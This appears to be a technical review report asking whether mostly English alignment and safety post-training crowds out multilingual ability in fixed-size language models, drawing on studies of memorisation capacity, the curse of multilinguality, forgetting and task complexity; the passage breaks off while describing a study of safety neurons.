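# Does alignment fine-tuning compete with multilingual capacity inside fixed-size models?

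## What would it mean for alignment training and languages to compete inside a model?

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Its predictions depend on its parameters (also called weights), which are numbers that training adjusts. The developer sets the number of parameters before training starts. Models whose weights anyone can download have from about a hundred million to more than a trillion parameters. The same set of parameters must support everything a model can do, including using Swahili grammar, naming the capital of Tanzania and refusing to help with a crime.

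Models learn most of what they know about languages from ordinary text. Developers then train them to behave as assistants, in a shorter round that is mostly in English, and this often makes the models slightly worse at things they could already do. Chen and Jumelet (2026), in *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability*, tested six families of models on grammar in 101 languages. Averaged over the largest model in each family, accuracy at picking the grammatical sentence out of a pair fell from 81.9% before the later training to 78.3% after it. The models may have had no spare capacity, so that learning the new behaviour displaced some of what they had learned before. If so, only a larger model or fewer demands would help. But a model with spare capacity can lose ability too, and some of the ability that looks lost may still be there.

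### From base model to assistant

Training begins with pretraining on a very large body of general text. Software splits the text into tokens (words or parts of words), and pretraining adjusts the model's parameters to make each next token more probable given the ones before it. The resulting base model continues text fluently, but it may well follow a question with another question instead of an answer.

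Post-training follows pretraining and shapes how the model behaves. It usually starts with instruction tuning, which trains the model on example requests paired with good answers. The objective is still next-token prediction, as *OLMo-Detect* (2026) describes for one open recipe, so the main change from pretraining is in the data. Preference training then uses comparisons between two answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a separate reward model learns to predict which answer people prefer, and the language model learns by trial and error to produce answers that earn a high reward. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) drops the reward model and trains the language model directly on the chosen and rejected answers. Some recipes finish with reinforcement learning in which a fixed rule decides the reward, such as whether the final number in a calculation is correct.

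Safety training teaches the model to refuse harmful requests and avoid harmful output. Developers can mix safety examples into other training stages instead of adding a separate one, as the Allen Institute for AI did with its Olmo 3 models. The institute published the data for every stage, so the proportions are known. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then instruction tuning of the 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on about 2.27 million examples. About 90,000 of these are safety examples and 99,000 come from Aya, a multilingual collection, so each makes up around 4%. The DPO stage uses 200,000 prompts, about 4,000 of them from Aya. For the 32-billion-parameter model, building the base model took about 47 days and post-training took about nine.

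### Why the data is mostly English

*Lost in Translation* (2023) traces the imbalance to a feedback loop. English has far more text than any other language, which attracts researchers, and their work creates demand for more English data. Developers seem to increase the imbalance further. *Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development* (2026) had widely used open models generate 100,000 passages each, as a rough sample of their training data. English made up a much larger share of these passages than it does of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages.

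Post-training data can be even more skewed toward English. Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025), in *Fixing It in Post*, labelled the examples in two popular open instruction-tuning sets and found that Tulu was 95% English and SmolTalk 99%. Extending such sets to another language has usually meant translating them, filling in templates or writing new examples by hand, according to *Pragyaan* (2025), a project on Indian languages.

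Safety data has the same problem. In *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research*, Yong, Ermis and colleagues reviewed nearly 300 publications from 2020 to 2024 and found that even well-resourced languages other than English got minimal attention. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) points out that existing safety datasets are also English in their cultural assumptions. *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (2026), an audit of French, Swahili and Hausa resources by the group Black in AI Safety & Ethics, found no native-language coverage of self-harm or sexual content in Swahili or Hausa.

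That audit classifies Swahili as a mid-resource language, while Dhaliwal, Chaurasia and colleagues (2026) classify it as low-resource in *English is Not All You Need*. A low-resource language is one with little text in the training data, but each study sets its own threshold. Chen and Jumelet use the number of tokens in Common Crawl. Of their 101 languages, 36 have ten million tokens or fewer, while seven, including English, have more than a hundred billion each.

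### Room to store and room to compute

Capacity is how much a model of a given size can store or compute. Storage is easier to measure. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained models on random data, which has no patterns, so a model can only predict it by memorising it. Memorisation levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Experiments with made-up biographies, in which a model must learn each person's birth date, university and employer, give about 2 bits per parameter. At those rates, a model with 7 billion parameters can hold 14 to 25 billion bits, or about two to three gigabytes. The rate may not be constant, though, so parameter count alone is not enough to determine whether a model is full. *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026) reports that the number of facts a standard model can memorise grows faster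 than its parameter count.

A model can gain computing ability without gaining parameters or storage. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) tested networks that run the same layers several times before answering, which adds steps of work but no parameters. Storage stayed at about 2 bits per parameter. But at the hardest setting of a nested arithmetic task, with expressions of length 24, a two-layer network went from 7.5% correct to 78% when its layers ran six times.

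Post-training and languages may not draw on the same share of a model's parameters. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) divides the parameters into a share for facts, a share for procedures such as reasoning and following instructions, and a share for language itself, such as vocabulary and grammar. Newer models fit more procedural skill into the same size, but across 100 open models with known release dates, Li found no significant improvement over time in factual recall for a given size. On this view, a habit of refusing certain requests could take up little capacity, while the names of East African towns could take up a lot. However, Li's questions mainly test the factual share, and all three shares come out of one total, so post-training and languages could still compete.

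When a model of fixed size is pretrained on more languages, its performance per language falls, a form of crowding that researchers call the curse of multilinguality. They call it transfer when training on one language or task helps another, and interference when it does harm. A test score usually reflects the balance of the two.

### The alignment tax

Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, call a model aligned if it is helpful, honest and harmless. They describe the alignment tax as a general concern that aligned models may be weaker than unaligned ones. They also allow for an alignment bonus, which their larger models showed on programming tasks. In this report, the tax is the ability a model loses during instruction or safety training. Chen and Jumelet compute it by subtracting the post-trained model's accuracy from the base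 model's.

The subtraction can mislead. Random guessing scores about 50% on a test with two options. The base models averaged 98% in the seven best-resourced languages but only 65% in the 36 languages with the least text, where their scores had little room to fall. A grader may also mark down a correct answer because it is in English. It is better to measure language consistency, the share of answers in the language of the question, separately from knowledge.

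### One wrong answer, three explanations

Suppose someone asks a base model in Swahili for the capital of Tanzania, and it correctly answers Dodoma. After post-training, the model answers the same question with Dar es Salaam.

Competition for capacity would mean that the model had no room for both its old knowledge and the new behaviour. Alignment training would have reused some of the parameters that linked the Swahili question to Dodoma. More Swahili training could restore that link, but the model would then lose some other fact or part of the new behaviour.

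Overwriting would mean that alignment training damaged the model's existing language abilities even though it had room to keep both. Training changes whichever weights reduce the error on the current examples, so if none of those examples is in Swahili, nothing protects the weights that Swahili relied on. *Towards Training Recurrent Neural Networks for Lifelong Learning* (2018) distinguishes this from a lack of capacity: a model can forget because it is full, but ample capacity doesn't prevent forgetting, and a model that never forgets may fill up sooner. The usual way to prevent overwriting is replay, which mixes earlier training data into later training.

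Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) isolate the effect in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*. They trained models on an artificial grammar, then continued training on sentences that used only half of its rules. After very long training, the models' internal representations of the unused rules decayed. Lack of capacity is an unlikely cause, because there were no new rules to learn. A penalty that pulled the weights back towards their pretrained values delayed or prevented the decay.

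Masking would mean that Dodoma is still in the weights but ordinary prompts no longer bring it out. Rewording the question, or putting two or three Swahili questions and their answers before it, would recover the answer. This fits the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model acquires its knowledge in pretraining and that post-training mainly teaches format and style. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) compared models' answers with what simple classifiers could detect in their internal states. After post-training, the models' answers distinguished human-written from AI-written German texts less well on average, although the classifiers separated the texts well. But several base models judged the truth of negated statements poorly, and post-training repaired those answers. Li estimates that refusals can also mask knowledge, suppressing factual recall by tens of percentage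 points in heavily safety-tuned models.

The explanations make different predictions about the Swahili question.

| | Competition for capacity | Overwriting | Masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the loss follows | How full the model already is | The data mix, and how far the weights move | How far post-training changes the model's usual way of answering |
| Larger model, same recipe | Smaller loss | No firm prediction, though the loss may shrink | No firm prediction |
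| Replay of Swahili text | Saves Swahili at the expense of something else | Prevents the loss | May help, so it is a poor test |
| A different prompt, or a few examples | Little recovery | Little recovery | Recovery |
| Removing the loss at the same size | Impossible without giving something up | Possible, with other data or smaller changes to the weights | Possible, sometimes with no further training |

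Comparing model sizes is only a limited test of competition. If alignment training and languages compete for capacity, a larger model should lose less multilingual ability, but the same result could occur because smaller models may be more prone to overwriting. *BatchEnsemble* (2020) lists adding parameters for each new task among the standard remedies for forgetting. This remedy works by leaving the old task's weights unchanged, so its success would not show that the model had lacked capacity.

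Experiments that change the data mix are similarly hard to interpret. When developers replace some English examples with examples in other languages and the model gets worse at English, the cause may be limited capacity or just less English training data. Dhaliwal and colleagues held the amount of data per language constant for that reason.

Tests of whether a lost ability can be recovered also need a control. *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (2025) reports that accuracy on an old task fell from nearly 100% to around 10% within 150 training steps. The researchers then retrained the model briefly on half of the old material and tested it on the other half, so that a good score could not come from relearning the answers. They concluded that the knowledge had survived. When a prompt is used to recover the ability, the control is to give the base model the same prompt.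 Chen and Jumelet put a short cue in the test language before each sentence, and average accuracy rose from 78.3% to 80.6% in the post-trained models and from 81.9% to 84.0% in the base models. The average gap hardly changed, so the rise in the post-trained models is not good evidence that the cue restored hidden ability.

Several causes can operate in one training run. In the grammar experiment, masking came first. The models soon stopped producing the dropped rules but could still interpret them in their input, and that ability faded only after orders of magnitude more training. Halving the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, roughly doubles the time until masking and quadruples the time until the ability fades. Luo and colleagues saw a similar sequence in a model they pretrained on two languages and then fine-tuned on one.

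In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) produced different kinds of forgetting in the same pretrained model by changing only the new data. They taught it two sets of invented biographies, A and B, then fine-tuned it on new people. When the new facts overlapped with both old sets, recall of both declined slowly and steadily. When the new facts overlapped only with B, recall of A collapsed, partly recovered without further training on A, and later eroded. If they had measured accuracy only at the bottom of that collapse, A would have looked erased. Palit and colleagues conclude that accuracy at one point in training doesn't show whether knowledge is gone or only hidden.

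## How much does each added language cost a model of fixed size?

Adding a language to a model's training, like adding instruction data, gives the same parameters more to learn. Researchers have measured the effect of adding languages in more detail. Overwriting is also less likely in multilingual pretraining, which usually includes text in every language until the end and so works like constant replay. If performance in one language still drops as others are added, the model may lack capacity. But that language may also have received a smaller share of the training, or the languages may interfere by pulling shared weights in different directions.

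### From 7 languages to 100

*Unsupervised Cross-lingual Representation Learning at Scale* (Conneau, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2019) named the curse of multilinguality and described XLM-R, a Facebook AI model with 550 million parameters and 100 languages. XLM-R is trained to fill in hidden words rather than continue a text, and developers then fine-tune it for tasks such as classifying sentences. The main test was XNLI, a 15-language benchmark in which a model must classify whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither.

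To measure how adding languages affects accuracy, the researchers trained smaller models on Wikipedia text in 7 to 100 languages. Scores rose as the number of languages increased from 7 to 15, especially in Swahili and Urdu, which have little text and benefit from transfer from other languages. Beyond 15, scores fell in all languages. Average accuracy was 71.8% with 7 languages and 67.7% with 100.

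Conneau and colleagues then widened the network as they added languages, from 768 numbers in each internal vector for 7 languages to 960 for 30 and 1,152 for 100. The wider 30-language model matched the 7-language one, but the 100-language model still lagged. They attribute this gap to the vocabulary, the list of tokens a model can read. All three models had 150,000 tokens, so the 100-language model had few for each language. A larger vocabulary uses up parameters, because the model stores a vector for every token. But accuracy rose by 2.8% when the researchers enlarged a 100-language model's vocabulary from 32,000 to 256,000 tokens and narrowed the rest of the network to keep the total size constant. Some of the apparent shortage of capacity therefore came from how parameters were divided between the vocabulary and the rest of the network.

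Models without a vocabulary show the same decline, so vocabulary can't fully explain it. *Scaling Multilingual Pretraining of Pixel Language Models* (2026) tests models that read text as images. The researchers kept the data and compute for each language constant as they added others, so less training per language can't explain the result either. Scores on the four languages that all the multilingual models shared fell on all five benchmarks, and a larger model more than made up the loss.

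Both studies compared a larger model covering many languages with a smaller model covering few. Their results show that greater size can make up for the loss from added languages. They don't show whether a larger model loses less when the same number of languages is added, because extra parameters usually help however many languages a model covers.

### Gains for small languages, losses for large ones

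The performance lost by adding languages also depends on how much text a language already has. In *When Is Multilinguality a Curse?*, Chang, Arnett and colleagues (2023) trained more than 10,000 models, with up to 45 million parameters, covering 252 languages. Each model had one target language, with 1 million to 1 billion tokens of text. Most models also received text in ten other languages, without any reduction in the target language's data.

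The researchers expressed each result as the amount of target-language text that a model of the same size, trained on no other languages, would need to predict the target language equally well. For low-resource languages, adding other languages helped as much as adding up to 33% more target-language text. For high-resource languages, it hurt as much in some cases as removing over 85% of the target-language text. Related languages helped more, mainly when their sentence structure was similar.

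This pattern is consistent with limited capacity, which Chang and colleagues call the likely cause. With only a million tokens in a language, models of different sizes did about equally well, so size wasn't limiting them. With more text, size began to matter, and adding other languages hurt performance instead of helping. The study's design rules out a reduction in target-language data as the cause, but it doesn't rule out interference between languages. Its largest model is less than a hundredth the size of the 7-billion-parameter models that many developers now consider small.

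### Measuring transfer between two languages

*ATLAS* (Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues, 2025) extended the range to 8 billion parameters. It reports 774 training experiments, some with one language, some with two and some with more than 400.

For pairs of languages, they first trained a 2-billion-parameter model on 42 billion tokens of the target language and recorded its loss, a measure of how badly it predicts unseen text. They then trained a second model of the same size on equal amounts of the target and a source language, and counted the tokens it needed to reach the same loss. The transfer score is

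(2d − b) / d

where d is the 42 billion tokens and b is the total the bilingual model needed. If b is 84 billion, the model has read 42 billion tokens of the target, the source language has made no difference and the score is 0. If b is 63 billion, the score is +0.5 and the source has helped. If b is 105 billion, the score is −0.5 and the source has interfered.

Related languages such as Spanish and Portuguese helped each other. But the average score was −0.23 for pairs with the same script and −0.39 for pairs with different scripts, so the typical pair interfered. English was among the five most helpful sources for 19 of the 30 target languages. Often only one language in a pair helped the other. Across all pairs, how much language A helped B did not predict how much B helped A. The researchers measured 80 pairs directly and estimated the others from how fine-tuning on one language changed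 the loss in another.

The scores of interfering language pairs moved closer to zero in larger models. Limited capacity in the smaller models would explain this, but so would conflict between the languages, if larger models can more easily keep them apart.

These experiments used a vocabulary of 64,000 tokens for more than 400 languages, which could have put some scripts at a disadvantage. To check this, von Rad, Stenetorp and Lu (2026), in *Alignment without Transfer*, trained 39 one-billion-parameter models with vocabularies that covered between 2 and 419 languages. With every vocabulary, adding English helped French, made little difference to German and harmed Arabic and Chinese. Adding any of these four languages made English worse, with a loss on average 2.6% higher than that of a monolingual model trained on the same amount of English.

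### A law for adding languages

To measure the curse itself, Longpre and colleagues trained models of 11 sizes on 12 mixtures, which contained from 4 to 50 languages in equal shares. They compared the results with monolingual models of the same size. The loss rose with every increase in the number of languages, and it rose less in larger models. They summarised the results in a formula:

L = L∞ + A·K^φ / N^α + B·K^ψ / D^β

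| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| L | Loss on unseen text in one language (lower is better) |
| K | Number of languages in the training mix |
| N | Number of parameters |
| D | Training tokens in that one language |
| L∞ | Loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data |
| A, B | Fitted constants that set the scale of the two terms |
| α, β | How quickly the loss falls with more parameters (α) or more data (β) |
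| φ | How quickly the parameter term grows as languages are added; the fit gives 0.11 |
| ψ | How quickly the data term grows as languages are added; the fit gives −0.04 |

With one language, K is 1 and the formula reduces to a standard scaling law, in which loss falls as parameters and data increase. Because φ is positive, quadrupling the number of languages multiplies the parameter term by 4^0.11, a rise of about 16%, since the added languages take up capacity. Because ψ is negative, the data term falls by about 5% if each language keeps the same amount of text, since what the model learns from one language carries over to others.

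Suppose a developer wants to serve four times as many languages without reducing performance in any of them. The solution that uses the least compute returns each term to its old value. For the parameter term, N must grow by a factor of 4^(φ/α), or about 1.4. For the data term, D must change by a factor of 4^(ψ/β), or about 0.68, so each language needs 32% less text than before. With four times as many languages, total data still grows by a factor of 2.74. Training compute is roughly proportional to parameters times tokens, so it rises about 3.8-fold.

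The compute needed grows almost in proportion to the number of languages, but the parameters needed grow much more slowly. Quadrupling the number of languages takes 1.4 times the parameters. It would take four times the parameters if every language needed its own separate part of the network, so most of the network serves many languages at once. By the same formula, going from one language to fifty would take roughly two and a half times the parameters.

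A developer who can't enlarge the model has to accept the 16% rise in the parameter term, but that term shrinks as models grow. The published figures imply an α of about 0.45, which makes the term roughly twenty times as large at 10 million parameters as at 8 billion. If the developer also keeps the total data fixed, each language gets a quarter of the text it had, and the data term rises by about 16% too. Some of what looks like crowding in a real model may therefore come from having less text per language.

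The formula gives an average, and it is least informative about the languages most at risk. The smaller mixtures contain mostly well-resourced languages, and Swahili appears only in the mixture of fifty. The formula also ignores the effect of repeating text, which would be necessary to give a language with little text an equal share. It treats all languages alike, although the choice of languages matters. On held-out mixtures, a related formula explained 66% of the variation in loss when it pooled the other languages, and 82% when it gave three of them their own weights.

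φ also doesn't separate limited capacity from other causes. The parameter term captures any harm that shrinks as the model grows, including interference that larger models handle better.

### Why other studies find steeper or flatter curves

In a very small model, the decline can start after two or three languages. In *The Curse of Multilinguality in Lexical Normalization*, Rahbar (2026) trained a model with 1.49 million parameters from scratch to turn informal spellings such as "tmrw" into standard ones in one to twelve languages. A score of 1 means perfect output, and 0 means no better than leaving the text unchanged. Averaged over ten languages, the score peaked at 0.316 with two training languages and fell to 0.191 with all twelve, a drop of about 40%. English fell from 0.384 when trained alone to 0.088. The average leaves out Spanish and Italian, where the model always scored below 0,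 but including them gives a similar drop.

Rahbar repeated the runs with the total training data held fixed, and the drop grew to 52%. This shows that the growing pool of data didn't cause the decline. However, with twelve languages, each gets only a fraction of the fixed total, and that alone would lower the scores.

The original runs kept each language's full dataset but stopped after at most 8,000 steps of 256 tokens, so a model trained only on English could go through its examples about 58 times, and a model trained on all twelve datasets only about seven times. The result is good evidence that crowding hurts tiny models, but Rahbar acknowledges that the design doesn't separate the possible causes, which are fewer parameters per language, less exposure to each language, and interference between languages. Rahbar uses "capacity" to cover all three.

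In models about two thousand times that size, adding languages can leave the English loss almost unchanged. In *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining*, Foroutan, Teiletche and colleagues (2025) trained 3-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens. English always made up 40 billion of them, and the rest covered between 25 and 400 other languages. When those languages appeared in their natural proportions, the English loss was 2.678 with both 25 and 400 of them. When low-resource languages had a larger share, the English loss rose slightly, from 2.675 with 25 languages to 2.707 with 400.

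The flat curve doesn't prove that the model had spare capacity, because in natural proportions the last few hundred languages contribute very little text and so add little for the model to learn. Foroutan and colleagues conclude that the number of languages matters less than the model's limited capacity and the noisy data of low-resource languages. Their evidence about the number of languages is strong. But they ran this comparison at a single model size and didn't vary data quality separately, so it doesn't test whether limited capacity and noisy data are the causes.

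Two of their other experiments are more relevant to English post-training. In one, they held the text in other languages at 90 billion tokens and added English until it made up 60% of the mix. Performance in the other languages hardly dropped. So a model can train on a large amount of English without losing much ability in other languages, as long as its training still includes text in those languages.

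In the other experiment, training began with English alone or with a few major languages, and the rest were added later. At each switch, the loss rose for the languages the model already knew, then fell back as training on all of them continued. By the end, the non-English languages had reached about the same loss regardless of the order. The temporary rise resembles overwriting, and continuing to train on the earlier languages was enough to reverse it. Post-training that is mostly in English lacks this correction because it includes little text in the other languages.

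### How much room would languages need in principle?

Part of a model hardly needs to grow at all, as Bafna, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *There Is No Theoretical Curse of Multilinguality for Embedding Space Structure*, have proved. An embedding is the list of numbers with which a model represents a word or a text, and the length of the list is its number of dimensions. The proof sets three requirements:

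- Within each language, concepts must have the same order of similarity as in a good reference space, so that "dog" is closer to "cat" than to "bark" in German as well as in English.
- Translations of a concept must lie closer to each other than to any other concept.
- No two embeddings may coincide.

The proof builds a space that meets all three. Take a vector z of length 1 for the concept "dog", and attach a short vector u of length r for the language. The English and German embeddings then share z and differ in u. After rescaling, the similarity of any two embeddings is

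(z·z′ + u·u′) / (1 + r²)

Within one language, the second term is always the same, so the order of similarity between concepts depends only on z. Across languages, translations stay closest if all the language vectors point in similar, but not identical, directions. The number of such directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, so the number of dimensions needed grows only logarithmically with the number of languages. Bafna and colleagues also prove that no other arrangement can make it grow more slowly. About 30 extra dimensions are enough for 7,000 languages, compared with the 1,024 dimensions in XLM-R's vectors.

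The theorem covers the finished embeddings but not the parameters that produce them. A model must still store the vocabulary and grammar needed to map a Swahili sentence to the right point in the embedding space, as well as the facts needed to answer a question. The proof also assumes that all languages share one set of concepts, and the researchers note that concepts specific to one language would need additional dimensions.

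The theorem also does not show that training will find such an arrangement. In the researchers' experiments, with small four-layer models and up to 100 languages, the embeddings got worse in four of eight set-ups as languages were added. The set-ups that avoided this generally kept plenty of text for the languages under test.

### Storing the same fact in every language

The arrangement in the proof saves space because all languages share one copy of each concept. A trained model may keep separate copies instead. If it stores the fact that Dodoma is the capital of Tanzania separately for each of 50 languages, that fact takes up as much space as 50 facts stored once. Since a model can hold only a few bits per parameter, the extra copies leave less room for anything else.

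Howe and Wingate (2026), in *Language models struggle with compartmentalization*, created an extreme version of this problem. They used up to eight copies of an English vocabulary, with a different token for "apple" in each, and encoded an equal share of the English text with each copy. For the model, the copies functioned like separate languages with the same grammar and the same kind of content but no words in common.

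In models from about a million to a billion parameters, the final loss rose with the number of copies. In one comparison, a model with eight copies needed five times as many training steps as a model with one copy to reach the same loss, even though its extra vocabulary gave it more parameters.

The slowdown disappeared when the researchers gave all copies of a word the same starting vector. When they took a finished model with one vocabulary and duplicated its word vectors, it returned to its old performance after about 2% of the original training steps. The model had enough capacity for all the copies, but ordinary training didn't reach the solution in which the copies shared it.

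Redundant storage therefore makes it hard to tell a full model from a badly organised one. A model that fills up with duplicates will lose ability when it has to learn something new, and a larger model will lose less, as we would expect from competition for capacity. But better training could free up room without adding parameters.

Adding translated text often failed to help. The models quickly learned to convert one copy of the vocabulary into another, but usually kept storing the copies separately. A billion-parameter model with eight copies improved only when translation pairs made up half of its data.

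Evidence from real languages is more limited. Howe and Wingate trained models with 87 million to 620 million parameters on English and Chinese Wikipedia. Ordinary joint training did only slightly better than training with two completely separate vocabularies, which suggests the models shared little between the languages. The runs were short, and the researchers make no claim about larger models.

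They also tested the same facts in two formats, using a 35-million-parameter model and 15,000 invented people. A model that saw only biographies completed 83.8% of the facts in that format. When another model also saw the facts as questions and answers, it answered nearly all the questions, but its recall in the biography format fell to 18.8%. Giving each format its own vocabulary, which adds some parameters, raised that recall to 51.5%. The formats must have interfered with each other, because storing each fact twice would not by itself explain why separating them helped.

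Von Rad and colleagues tested sharing more directly in the billion-parameter models they trained. For facts that a model knew in both of its languages, they switched off the 100 neurons that mattered most for the fact in one language and measured the damage to the answer in the other. They divided this by the damage from switching off the second language's own top 100 neurons, after correcting for general damage to factual recall. A ratio of 1 would mean that both sets of neurons mattered equally to the answer in the second language.

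With the vocabulary for 419 languages, the ratio was 0.34 for English and French and 0.10 for English and Arabic. With a vocabulary of the same size built only for the two languages in each pair, it rose to 0.56 and 0.33. A better division of the vocabulary thus led to more sharing in a network of the same size. But transfer between the languages did not improve, so it remains unclear whether the models used any capacity they saved.

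## How much of a model does alignment training need?

By the ATLAS law, serving four times as many languages takes about 1.4 times the parameters. Whether alignment training could crowd languages out depends on how much capacity it uses. Nobody seems to have measured this directly, but researchers have estimated how many bits a model can store and how few bits it takes to make a base model good at a new task.

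### Measuring how much a model can store

To count the facts in a model, a researcher needs to know exactly how much information the training text contains. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, therefore based the 2-bit estimate on made-up biographies. They generated up to 20 million people and drew each one's birth date, birth city, university, field of study and employer at random from fixed lists. With 300 universities on the list, a person's university carries log₂ 300, or about 8.2 bits. The five attributes together carry about 47 bits, and because they are random, no model can store them in fewer.

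The researchers trained models of many sizes from scratch on the biographies, then used each model's accuracy to calculate the minimum number of bits it must have stored. The maximum of 2 bits per parameter held for a wide range of model shapes and datasets. A model with 100 million parameters can therefore store the details of roughly four million invented people.

A model reaches that rate only if each fact appears about 1,000 times in training. With 100 appearances, the rate drops to 1 bit per parameter. Junk text lowers it further. When seven-eighths of the training tokens were junk and each useful fact appeared 100 times, models stored only a twentieth as much useful knowledge. With 1,000 appearances, junk reduced the amount stored by a factor of only 1.3. So a model may store few facts about Tanzania in Swahili because those facts appeared too rarely in training, even if it had room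 for them.

Morris and colleagues arrived at their figure of 3.6 bits per parameter by training models on random sequences of 64 tokens. The tokens came from a vocabulary of 2,048, so they carried 11 bits each and a sequence contained 704 bits. The researchers measured how much better than chance a trained model predicted the sequences, converted this into bits, and enlarged the dataset until the total stopped rising. For a model with 6.9 million parameters, the total levelled off at about 25 million bits, or about 36,000 sequences. Storing each parameter in 32 bits instead of 16 raised capacity by less than 10%.

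Morris and colleagues' figure counts everything a model has memorised, while Allen-Zhu and Li's counts only facts the model can use, for example to answer a question. For knowledge about the world, the lower figure is probably the better guide. Both figures come from artificial data, but real models also seem to have a storage limit that depends on size. Across 93 open models, accuracy on Li's questions about mostly obscure facts rose with the logarithm of parameter count, which explained 91% of the variation.

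Large models may already have no spare capacity for memorisation. When Morris and colleagues trained models on real text, the models memorised passages until they reached their limit, then began to replace memorised detail with general patterns. Developers now train models on trillions of tokens, far more than the models could memorise, so anything new they learn may have to displace information they already store. But that information could be worthless, such as the exact wording of a web page.

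### The shortest program that teaches a task

If the superficial alignment hypothesis is right, post-training should need little room, because the knowledge is already in the base model. Researchers had supported the hypothesis in several ways: by fine-tuning on only 1,000 examples, by training less than 1% as many parameters as the model has, or by changing nothing but the prompt. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, put these results on a common scale. Their measure, task complexity, is the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score on a task:

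C(T_δ | θ) = min { length of P : score_T(P_θ) ≥ δ }

T is the task, δ is the target score, and P_θ is a program P that can use a model with weights θ. The program's length doesn't include the model. The hypothesis is then that many tasks that would otherwise need a very long program need only a short one once a pretrained model is available.

A program can adapt the model using a prompt with a few worked examples, a small set of additional weights, or compressed training examples together with the code to fine-tune the model on them. The researchers count everything in the program except standard software libraries toward its length. No procedure can identify the shortest program with certainty, so they tried many programs and recorded the best score at each length. Each reported length is therefore an upper bound on the shortest length that achieves that score.

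The experiments used base versions of SmolLM3 (3 billion parameters) and Olmo 3 (7 and 32 billion). The tasks were grade-school maths problems, English-to-French translation, and following instructions that software can check, such as a ban on commas. Without adaptation, the base models solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of the maths problems. The table compares the sizes of some of the programs with how much each model can store at 2 bits per parameter.

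| Base model | Task | Program length | Score | Length relative to the model's storage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 32B | Maths | 545 bytes | 72.2% | 1 part in 15 million |
| Olmo 3 32B | Maths | 151 kilobytes | 78.4% | 1 part in 53,000 |
| Olmo 3 7B | Translation | 499 bytes | 34.4 BLEU, up from 22.6 | 1 part in 3.5 million |
| Olmo 3 7B | Maths, best score | 625 kilobytes | 67.6% | 1 part in 2,800 |
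| Olmo 3 7B | Instructions, best score | 3.1 megabytes | 68.5% | 1 part in 560 |
| SmolLM3 3B | Maths, best score | 6.2 gigabytes | 58.4% | 8 times the storage |

BLEU measures how closely a translation matches a reference translation. The shortest programs are mostly prompts, which change no weights and so use none of the model's capacity. They show that the model already had the ability.

### From 151 kilobytes to a share of the model

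At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters can hold 16 billion bits, or 2 gigabytes. A 151-kilobyte program is about 1.2 million bits, or one part in 13,000 of that capacity. The same space could hold the details of about 26,000 of Allen-Zhu and Li's invented people. Even if the model needed a separate copy of the program for each of 100 languages, the copies would take up 15 megabytes, less than 1% of its capacity.

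If alignment training needed this little capacity, competition for capacity could hardly explain a broad loss of ability, though it could still matter for a single language. Suppose a language accounts for a thousandth of what the model stores, or 16 million bits. If all the displaced information came from that language, the language would lose about 7.5% of its share. But a lack of capacity alone does not explain why the loss would fall on that language instead of spreading across the model.

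The 151-kilobyte figure comes from a 32-billion-parameter model on maths problems. Olmo 3 7B needed four times as much to reach its best maths score, and about twenty times as much for instructions. Even the larger amount is less than 0.2% of its storage. These are upper bounds, so the true minimum may be lower.

SmolLM3's 6.2-gigabyte program is about as large as the model's complete set of weights at 16 bits each. A model of that size can't store that much learned information, so the figure can't measure what the model learned and isn't the counterexample it appears to be. The maths examples used for training take up only about 4 megabytes once the model has compressed them, and fine-tuning can't add more information than its data contains.

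After ordinary post-training, a program of about a kilobyte was enough to bring SmolLM3 and Olmo 3 7B close to their best scores. Post-training must have put into the weights much of what the longer programs had supplied. Part of the effect may come from the post-training data, which included training material for both the maths test and the instruction test.

None of the tasks involved safety, but the amount of safety data gives a rough upper limit on how much capacity safety training needs, because a model can't learn more from examples than they contain. The 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 reasoning model trained on about 90,000 safety examples. If each is 500 tokens long and the base model can compress it to two bits per token, together they contain 90 million bits, or about 0.6% of what the model can store.

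The same calculation doesn't give a useful upper limit on the capacity that post-training as a whole needs. Vergara-Browne and colleagues put Olmo 3's post-training data at 45 billion tokens. At two bits per token, that data would contain more than six times as much information as the 7-billion-parameter model can hold. Most of this information is probably redundant or never learned, but the size of the data doesn't rule out post-training needing substantial capacity.

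The number of parameters needed also depends on the type of training. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to 91% on the same maths test by training 13 parameters, or 26 bytes. That was within 5% of the result from training the whole model. Supervised training, which includes instruction tuning, had to put many more bits into the model to perform well. However, the starting model had already gone through post-training, so the result doesn't show how many parameters it takes to turn a base model into an assistant.

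Ordinary post-training also isn't designed to keep weight changes small, and full fine-tuning can alter every parameter. Vergara-Browne and colleagues discuss an earlier method that compresses the difference between a model's weights before and after fine-tuning to about 1 bit per parameter. For SmolLM3, that would be about 3 billion bits, a hundred times the size of the compressed maths data. The weights can therefore change far more than the new information requires, which raises the risk of overwriting.

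### Where safety behaviour sits

If safety behaviour takes up little room, it might depend on a small, identifiable part of the network. In *Who Transfers Safety?*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) looked for such a part in the attention layers, which move information between the tokens of a text. They treated single rows or columns of the weight matrices as neurons. For each language, they took the 3% of neurons with the greatest effect on the model's output for harmful prompts, then removed those that were also in the top 3% for harmless prompts. They called the rest the language's safety neurons.

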